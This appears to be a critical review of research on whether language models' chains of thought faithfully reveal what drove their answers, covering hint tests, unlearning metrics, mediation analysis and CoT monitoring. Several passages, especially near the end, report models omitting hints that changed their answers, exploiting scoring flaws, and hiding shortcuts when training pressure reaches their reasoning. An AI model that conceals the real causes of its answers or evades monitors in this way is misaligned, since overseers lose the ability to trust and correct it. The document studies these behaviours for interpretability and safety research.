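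An example from Zaman and Srivastava shows why reading the CoT can't settle this. A model was asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it wrote that the path must be complete and answered "closed". With a hint pointing to "open", it wrote that electricity needs an unobstructed path and answered "open". Perhaps the hint made the model think of obstructions, which led it to "open", in which case the CoT is incomplete. But the model would have written the same text if it had instead taken "open" from the hint and made up a reason to fit.

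### The hint test on five models

Zaman and Srivastava used three question sets: ARC-Easy (2,376 school science questions), OpenbookQA (500 science questions) and StrategyQA (229 yes-or-no questions that require several facts). They tested three small models: gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. They later ran most of the experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, using only OpenbookQA and StrategyQA.

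Each hint pointed to an option chosen at random from those the model had not picked. There were three types:

- Professor: a sentence says that a Stanford professor favours the option.
- Metadata: the answer appears in XML, a format for labelling data.
- Black squares: black squares mark the correct options in the example questions and the suggested option in the real one.

A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged whether each CoT acknowledged the hint's influence. Only answers that switched to the hinted option counted. The test classified between 80% and 100% of the small models' switched answers as unfaithful under the professor hint, and at least 96% under the other two hints. The larger models had somewhat lower rates under the professor hint, and the lowest was 65%, for Qwen on OpenbookQA.

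The hints differed greatly in strength. On ARC-Easy, gemma switched 2,282 of its 2,376 answers with the metadata hint and only 69 with the black squares hint. Models often change a few answers after any change to the prompt, so some of those 69 switches may have had little to do with what the squares suggested.

### Do other metrics agree?

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other metrics to the CoTs that had failed the hint test. The first was Filler Tokens, which replaces the CoT with dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes.

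The second was Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), from Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. Belinkov, Zaman's co-author on the translation study, also co-wrote this paper. FUR splits the CoT into sentences. For each sentence, it adjusts the model's weights to make that sentence less likely, then asks the question again and has the model answer without a CoT. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, the whole CoT counts as faithful. Tutek and colleagues prefer this to editing the text because a model can often reconstruct a deleted step from what it knows.

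The table gives the results for the professor hint.

| Model | Questions | Failed the hint test, of switched answers | Faithful by Filler Tokens | Faithful by FUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-3-4b | ARC-Easy | 1,181 of 1,427 | 531 of 1,181 | 239 of 711 |
| gemma-3-4b | OpenbookQA | 233 of 292 | 34 of 233 | 25 of 191 |
| gemma-3-4b | StrategyQA | 83 of 102 | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Easy | 158 of 161 | 61 of 158 | 54 of 83 |
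| Llama-3.2-3B | OpenbookQA | 54 of 54 | 16 of 54 | 32 of 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | StrategyQA | 68 of 72 | 12 of 68 | 47 of 56 |
| Llama-3-8B | ARC-Easy | 318 of 345 | 44 of 78 | 25 of 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenbookQA | 175 of 179 | 7 of 24 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 150 of 152 | 2 of 16 | 11 of 15 |

Across all three hints and question sets, FUR counted 76% of the CoTs it could score as faithful for Llama-3.2-3B, 77% for Llama-3-8B and 26% for gemma. The figures for Filler Tokens were 41%, 48% and 24%. Zaman and Srivastava tested the larger models with Filler Tokens only, and those results varied even more. With the black squares hint, 47 of Qwen's 65 CoTs on OpenbookQA counted as faithful, while only 1 of Llama-3.3-70B's 659 did with the metadata hint.

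Some of these percentages come from very few cases. After a hint, Llama-3-8B often wrote an empty CoT or only end-of-text markers, and neither metric can score those. FUR could score only 122 of the 2,503 CoTs from this model that failed the hint test. Empty CoTs also inflate the model's failure rate on that test, since they can't mention the hint.

FUR also requires the model to give the same answer with and without its CoT. Replacing a CoT with dots is nearly the same as removing it, so a CoT that passes Filler Tokens will usually be ineligible for FUR. Of the 54 CoTs from Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, 16 passed Filler Tokens and 34 were eligible for FUR. The two metrics therefore mostly pick out different CoTs. The model needed a CoT that passes Filler Tokens to reach the hinted answer, while it would have given that answer without a CoT that passes FUR, although the knowledge in one of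 the CoT's steps helped to support it.

A long CoT has more chances to pass FUR because one step is enough. Unlearning also has side effects. For gemma on ARC-Easy with the professor hint, it changed 7.5% of answers to other questions from the same set. If a CoT had five steps, each with an independent 7.5% risk, it would pass by accident about 32% of the time, which is close to the 34% that passed. This estimate is rough, since the same calculation predicts 13% for gemma on StrategyQA, where none passed. Side effects this small can't explain the Llama results, such as 32 of 34 passing.

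The faithfulness score also depends on the strength of the unlearning. In a trial on OpenbookQA questions without hints, Zaman and Srivastava found that raising gemma's learning rate from 0.000003 to 0.000005 increased the share of faithful CoTs from 43% to 57%. They sensibly chose the strongest setting that left at least 95% of other answers unchanged, but a slightly different threshold would have given a noticeably different score.

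FUR can also miss faithful CoTs. Tutek and colleagues call its score a lower bound, because the unlearning may fail or the model may have a second valid route to the same answer. So the result of 0 of 83 doesn't prove that all 83 CoTs were unfaithful.

The disagreement shows that the metrics measure different things, but not which of them is wrong. The 2025 benchmark can't be used to settle this, because Zaman and Srivastava included neither FUR nor the hint test. The version of Filler Tokens that measures the change in probability ranked first in that benchmark. The 2026 study uses the yes-or-no version, which did much worse on FactCheck and Multi-hop.

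Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that Filler Tokens and FUR are related. On OpenbookQA, training models to do better on Filler Tokens raised a FUR-type score about 83% as much as training on that score directly. Angdembay and colleagues provide evidence against trusting metrics that damage the CoT. They collected CoTs that didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer, and their step-removal metric tended to rate these as more faithful than ordinary ones. They think a model can depend heavily on a made-up justification, which could also be true of some CoTs that pass Filler Tokens. However, they assumed that a CoT is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava reject this assumption.

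### Does a model mention the hint if it gets more tries?

Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if a CoT leaves out the hint because it is a compressed account, other CoTs for the same question should sometimes include it. They sampled 128 CoTs per question and computed faithful@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled CoTs acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

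Here $n$ is the number of samples that switch to the hinted answer, $c$ is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ include none of the $c$. In a hypothetical example where 8 of 64 samples acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 8/64 = 0.125 and faithful@16 is about 0.91.

Under the professor hint, gemma's score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, averaged over the question sets, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 0.8 by k = 32. Under the metadata and black-squares hints, most models' scores barely changed as k increased. The main exceptions were Qwen, and Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, whose scores rose under both hints.

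The abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to "tight token limits", but this experiment didn't test whether a longer CoT would have mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava considered giving models room for longer CoTs, but gave each model more attempts instead because a model may stop early anyway.

The rise in faithful@k is weak evidence by itself, because the formula means that faithful@k can never fall as k grows and must rise whenever some but not all samples acknowledge the hint. A model that mentioned the hint at random one time in eight would produce the steep curve in the invented example. Zaman and Srivastava recognise that faithful@k might merely pick out a model's occasional faithful CoTs. They argue that random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every type of hint, perhaps from different starting points, whereas the real curves rise sharply for one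 hint and hardly at all for the others. They also point to a separate analysis of whether the hint's influence passes through the CoT.

But different base rates alone can produce this pattern. When gemma wrote one CoT per question, the judge found an acknowledgement in 18% of switched answers under the professor hint and 0.5% under the metadata hint. If each sample independently had those chances of an acknowledgement, faithful@16 would be about 0.96 for the professor hint and 0.08 for metadata, so the first curve would climb steeply and the second would look almost flat. The hint types may still differ in a deeper way, but we can't tell from the shape of the curves.

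Sampling causes another problem, because a model may sometimes reach the hinted answer by chance. Angdembay and colleagues took questions that models had got wrong and gave the models the correct answer as a hint. They also asked the same questions twice more without the hint. Of the questions that the hint had seemed to fix, the models got only 25–29% wrong both times. If some of the $n$ samples would have reached the hinted answer without the hint, their CoTs may have had no influence from the hint to report.

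Zaman and Srivastava also say that faithful@k can't separate two kinds of omission. A model might follow one line of reasoning that uses the hint and not mention the hint, or it might follow several at once and write down one that doesn't use the hint. More samples should make an acknowledgement of the hint more likely in both cases.

### How reliable was the judge?

Sun and colleagues left the hint test out of their study because its results depend on how one identifies an acknowledgement of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against 100 CoTs they had labelled by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs on 80, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that it flagged 14 CoTs as acknowledging the hint, 5 of them correctly, and missed another 11 that did acknowledge it. Labelling every CoT "no acknowledgement" would have matched their labels on 84.

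The overall failure rate on the hint test was 86% according to the judge and 84% according to the human labels in this sample, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The missed acknowledgements matter more for the comparison with other metrics, since some CoTs that passed Filler Tokens or FUR may have acknowledged the hint after all. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated both tests using only CoTs that contained no words referring to the hint. A few scores fell slightly, but the overall pattern remained.

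Zaman and Srivastava consider false acknowledgements less worrying because their analysis focuses on CoTs that failed the hint test. The Filler Tokens and FUR results do focus on those CoTs, but faithful@k counts acknowledgements. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge wrongly found an acknowledgement in 11% of the CoTs that had none. If such errors were independent, 16 CoTs that never acknowledged the hint would have an 84% chance of producing at least one false acknowledgement. Errors must have been much rarer under the metadata and black-squares hints, or their faithful@k curves would have risen too. They could be common under the professor hint, since a CoT can mention the professor without saying that this affected the answer. GPT-4o made only one such error on the same 100 CoTs, but Zaman and Srivastava do not report faithful@k with GPT-4o as the judge.

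## Can a chain of thought carry a hint's influence without mentioning it, and what follows for interpretability?

Critics often say that when a CoT omits a hint, the model has settled on the hinted answer first and then written reasons to fit. If that were all, replacing the CoT with a different one would not change the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava tested this with causal mediation analysis, a method that Judea Pearl set out in 2001. It separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it. Here the cause is the hint, the intermediate step is the CoT, and the outcome is the probability of the hinted answer.

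### Swapping prompts and chains of thought

The model answers each question once without the hint and once with it, which gives two prompts and two CoTs that the analysis then mixes.

1. For the baseline, take the plain prompt with the CoT the model wrote for it, and record the probability of the hinted answer.
2. For the direct effect, swap in the hinted prompt but keep the old CoT. Any rise comes straight from the prompt.
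3. For the indirect effect, go back to the plain prompt and swap in the CoT that the model wrote under the hint. The hint itself is now gone, so any rise comes through the text.

In symbols, with $x$ and $c$ for the plain prompt and its CoT, $x_h$ and $c_h$ for the hinted ones, and $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{Direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

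$$\text{Indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

In an invented case, the baseline probability is 0.10. The hinted prompt with the original CoT raises it to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. The plain prompt with the hinted CoT raises it to 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.45. These two effects need not add up to the total effect. With the hinted prompt and the hinted CoT together, the probability might be 0.95, a rise of 0.85 rather than 0.70, because each can strengthen the other.

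### Results

Under the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The indirect effect was also significant for Llama-3.3-70B on both question sets it was tested on, and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA.

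Zaman and Srivastava left out Qwen on OpenbookQA because all of its CoTs contained words related to the hint. Of Qwen's 84 switched answers there, 55 had failed the hint test, so those 55 CoTs must have mentioned the hint in some way. Either the judge missed an acknowledgement, or the model mentioned the professor without acknowledging any influence. In both cases, a reader would still have learned that the hint was there.

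The other hints split more clearly, with the direct effect generally dominating under the metadata hint and the indirect effect under the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava's explanation is that metadata gives the answer away, which encourages the model to make up reasons afterwards, whereas the squares are subtle enough for the model to use while it reasons. So for metadata they accept much of the critics' charge.

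Some of the few answer switches under the black-squares hint may be accidental: the altered prompt leads to a slightly different CoT, which happens to favour the marked option, and the answer follows it. The indirect effect would then be large and the direct effect small, even if the model had not taken the squares as a hint. A neutral change to the prompt would show how often this happens, but the paper reports no such control.

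Qwen had negative indirect effects under the metadata hint on both question sets. When the hint was removed from the prompt, the CoT Qwen had written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely than its original CoT had. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that CoTs in reasoning models may play a "suppressive role" when the hint is implicit. If Qwen still chose the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint must have influenced the answer by another route and outweighed a CoT that, on balance, supported something else. That CoT would be a worse explanation than a made-up one, which would at least support the answer given.

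The paper also reports that CoTs lower the probability of the other options while raising that of the hinted one. This adds less than it seems to, because probabilities sum to 1 and any gain for the hinted option must be matched by a loss elsewhere. The two measurements differ only because a model gives some probability to words that aren't answer options.

### Does an indirect effect refute the charge?

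All eight example CoTs in the paper end by stating the answer, in words like "So, the answer is: (B) No". The paper doesn't say whether Zaman and Srivastava removed that line before measuring the effects. If they left it in, part of the indirect effect may be the model copying the stated answer. The measured direct effect would also be too small, because the old CoT ends with a different answer. The dominance of the direct effect under metadata would then be more striking, because the hint changed the model's answer even though the CoT explicitly stated another one.

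Removing the line would not fully settle the matter. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer first and then invents a good argument for it. Adding that argument to the plain prompt may well lead the model to the hinted answer, which would make the indirect effect positive. The swap measures how strongly the text influences the model's answer, but not whether the model had chosen that answer before writing.

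A CoT is eligible for FUR only if the model gives the same answer with and without it, so the paper's eligibility counts indicate how often the hint was enough by itself. Of gemma's CoTs that failed the hint test, 66% were eligible under the professor hint, 72% under metadata and 50% under black squares. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 62%, 52% and 45%. In roughly half to two thirds of cases, then, the model would have given the hinted answer without writing a CoT. It may have given some of these answers without a CoT even if there had been no hint, but the paper doesn't report this. Still, the CoT could be a made-up story in most cases. That description fits the rest poorly, because the model needed the text to reach the hinted answer.

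Zaman and Srivastava also examined the models with the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it most resembles. In CoTs that never mentioned the hint, they searched for places where words such as "Stanford" or "professor" ranked among the top five at some layer. These places clustered around the word "answer", contrast words such as "however", summing-up phrases, and the start of numbered steps. The numbered steps are the most interesting, since they might mean that the hint shapes the argument from the beginning. But the hint was still available to the model in the prompt throughout, and the search kept only the places where hint words appeared. The finding is suggestive at best, and Zaman and Srivastava say it doesn't show that the hint affects the answer.

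### Causing an answer and explaining it

In the electrical-path example, the metadata hint led the model to argue from an "unobstructed" path to the answer "open". If that reasoning is placed after the question without the hint, the model will very probably answer "open". The indirect effect would then be large, and the CoT would count as a cause of the answer.

But the model wrote "unobstructed" because of the hint, and the CoT doesn't show this. A CoT can cause an answer and still mislead readers about why it was written. For example, a manager might tell an employee which candidate to hire, and the employee might then write a memo listing that candidate's strengths. If the hiring committee follows the memo, the memo causes the decision, but it misleads anyone who reads it as an explanation of why this candidate was chosen.

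Another printed example supports Zaman and Srivastava better. Asked which elements lie to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table, a model first wrote that they were metals. When black squares marked the answer "nonmetals and gases", it wrote that elements to the right are nonmetals, which is true, and gave the marked answer. Perhaps the hint only prompted the model to recall a fact it already had. If so, the stated reason is real, and the CoT can fairly be called "incomplete". The indirect effect would look the same in both examples, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

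The analysis establishes only that a CoT can pass on a hint's influence without naming the hint. That is enough to reject the claim that such CoTs never affect the answer, but not to call them faithful, because they omit a hint that was part of how the model reached its answer.

### Later evidence

Four papers from 2026 help show when a model uses its own text and what that text leaves out. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a structure, such as a marking rubric or a step-by-step program trace, before making a decision. A fixed rule determined the decision from the structure, so the researchers knew what the decision should become when they edited the structure. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, followed 83% of edits to chemistry rubrics but only 17% of edits to program traces, although its answers had matched its own traces 74% of the time before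 the edits.

This is probably because a strong model can work out a program's output from the code without the trace, whereas the grade depends on adding up the rubric. Difficulty applying the rule was also part of the problem, most of which disappeared when an external tool did the last step. Somov and colleagues conclude that these structures are "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". They tested structured records, not free-form CoTs, but the description would also fit the mediation results, since a nonzero effect shows influence but not control.

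Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern across languages. They gave four models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages and damaged the CoTs in several ways, for instance by replacing one word with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this one-word mistake shifted 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. On questions that needed calculation or logic, dependence on the CoT did not rise in the same way. Their explanation is that a model leans on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer. (Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable, against 97% in English, so the comparison is less clean than one would like.)

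This may help to explain why direct and indirect effects vary so much between models and question sets, since a model needs its CoT less for an easy science question. Resck and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava to reconcile two earlier findings, that models depend more on their CoTs in languages other than English and that they almost never mention misleading hints in those languages. They suggest that monitoring CoTs may be most informative in low-resource languages. But the two findings are a reason not to treat dependence as disclosure, because a monitor could read a CoT that fully determines the answer and still learn nothing about the hint.

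Causes that a CoT omits can also be found in the model's internal activity. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a CoT, then removed the shared ones to see how far the answer's probability fell. Overlap was a poor predictor of this drop, since cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median drop. This is another reason not to read much into hint words that appear under the logit lens.

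In a case study, Wang and colleagues also found that some shared concepts that mattered to the answer did not appear in the CoT's wording. Zaman and Srivastava would expect such omissions in any short text. However, Wang and colleagues used only cases where the two answers agreed, and they read the features at the point of answering. Some of the shared features may therefore represent the answer itself, and removing those would lower the answer's probability whatever the reasoning had been.

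Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) come closest to measuring the gap between how a CoT influences the model and the reasoning it states. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, they map which earlier steps logically support each later step, then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on the steps before it. They count dependence on the supporting steps as faithful and any other dependence as unfaithful. For example, if the tenth step follows logically from the ninth but its wording depends heavily on the second, the CoT scores as less faithful. Unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater model uncertainty, but had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right.

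This measure doesn't count a hint's influence, though, because every term takes the prompt, including the hint, as given and counts only dependence on earlier steps. In the electrical example, "open" follows well enough from "unobstructed", so the CoT could score as faithful regardless of the hint's influence.

### Recommendations and the problem of monitoring

Zaman and Srivastava "do not claim all CoTs are faithful". They recommend that researchers who report the hint test also report mediation analysis and metrics based on damaging the CoT. They would keep the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence. This is sensible advice because the metrics behave so differently, but researchers still won't know which score to believe.

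They also argue that the hint test ends up measuring plausibility because it fixes in advance which factor the explanation should mention. This seems wrong to me, because the test focuses on the hint on the basis of an experiment in which adding it changed the answer, not on the basis of what a person would find convincing.

Their second recommendation is to use CoTs together with methods that act on a model's internals. Someone must first name a factor they are worried about, such as an applicant's race. Researchers can then look for its representation inside the model and alter it, whether or not the CoT mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava point to Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial and gender bias this way in 2025.

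That condition matters most for monitoring, where people or other models read CoTs to catch bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues (2025), who ran the hint tests, and Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider CoTs valuable for this purpose but warn against relying on them alone. For a monitor, an omitted cause is a failure even if the CoT helped produce the answer. The metadata hint is in effect a leaked answer key, and a monitor needs to detect that the model used it. Mediation analysis can reveal this only to someone who already knows about the leak and can rerun the model without it. Korbak and colleagues also call for causal checks on explanations, so the two sides disagree more about how alarming an omission is than about methods.

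Finally, Zaman and Srivastava advise against training models merely to mention toy hints. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues trained models to admit when they were exploiting flaws in how their work was scored, but the test cases closely resembled the training cases, so it is unclear how far this behavior generalizes. Zaman and Srivastava would prefer more general training that leads models to reveal the real-world factors behind their answers.

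Training can also make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training pressure reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant. Limited space can't explain the difference, because both models had the same room to mention their shortcuts.
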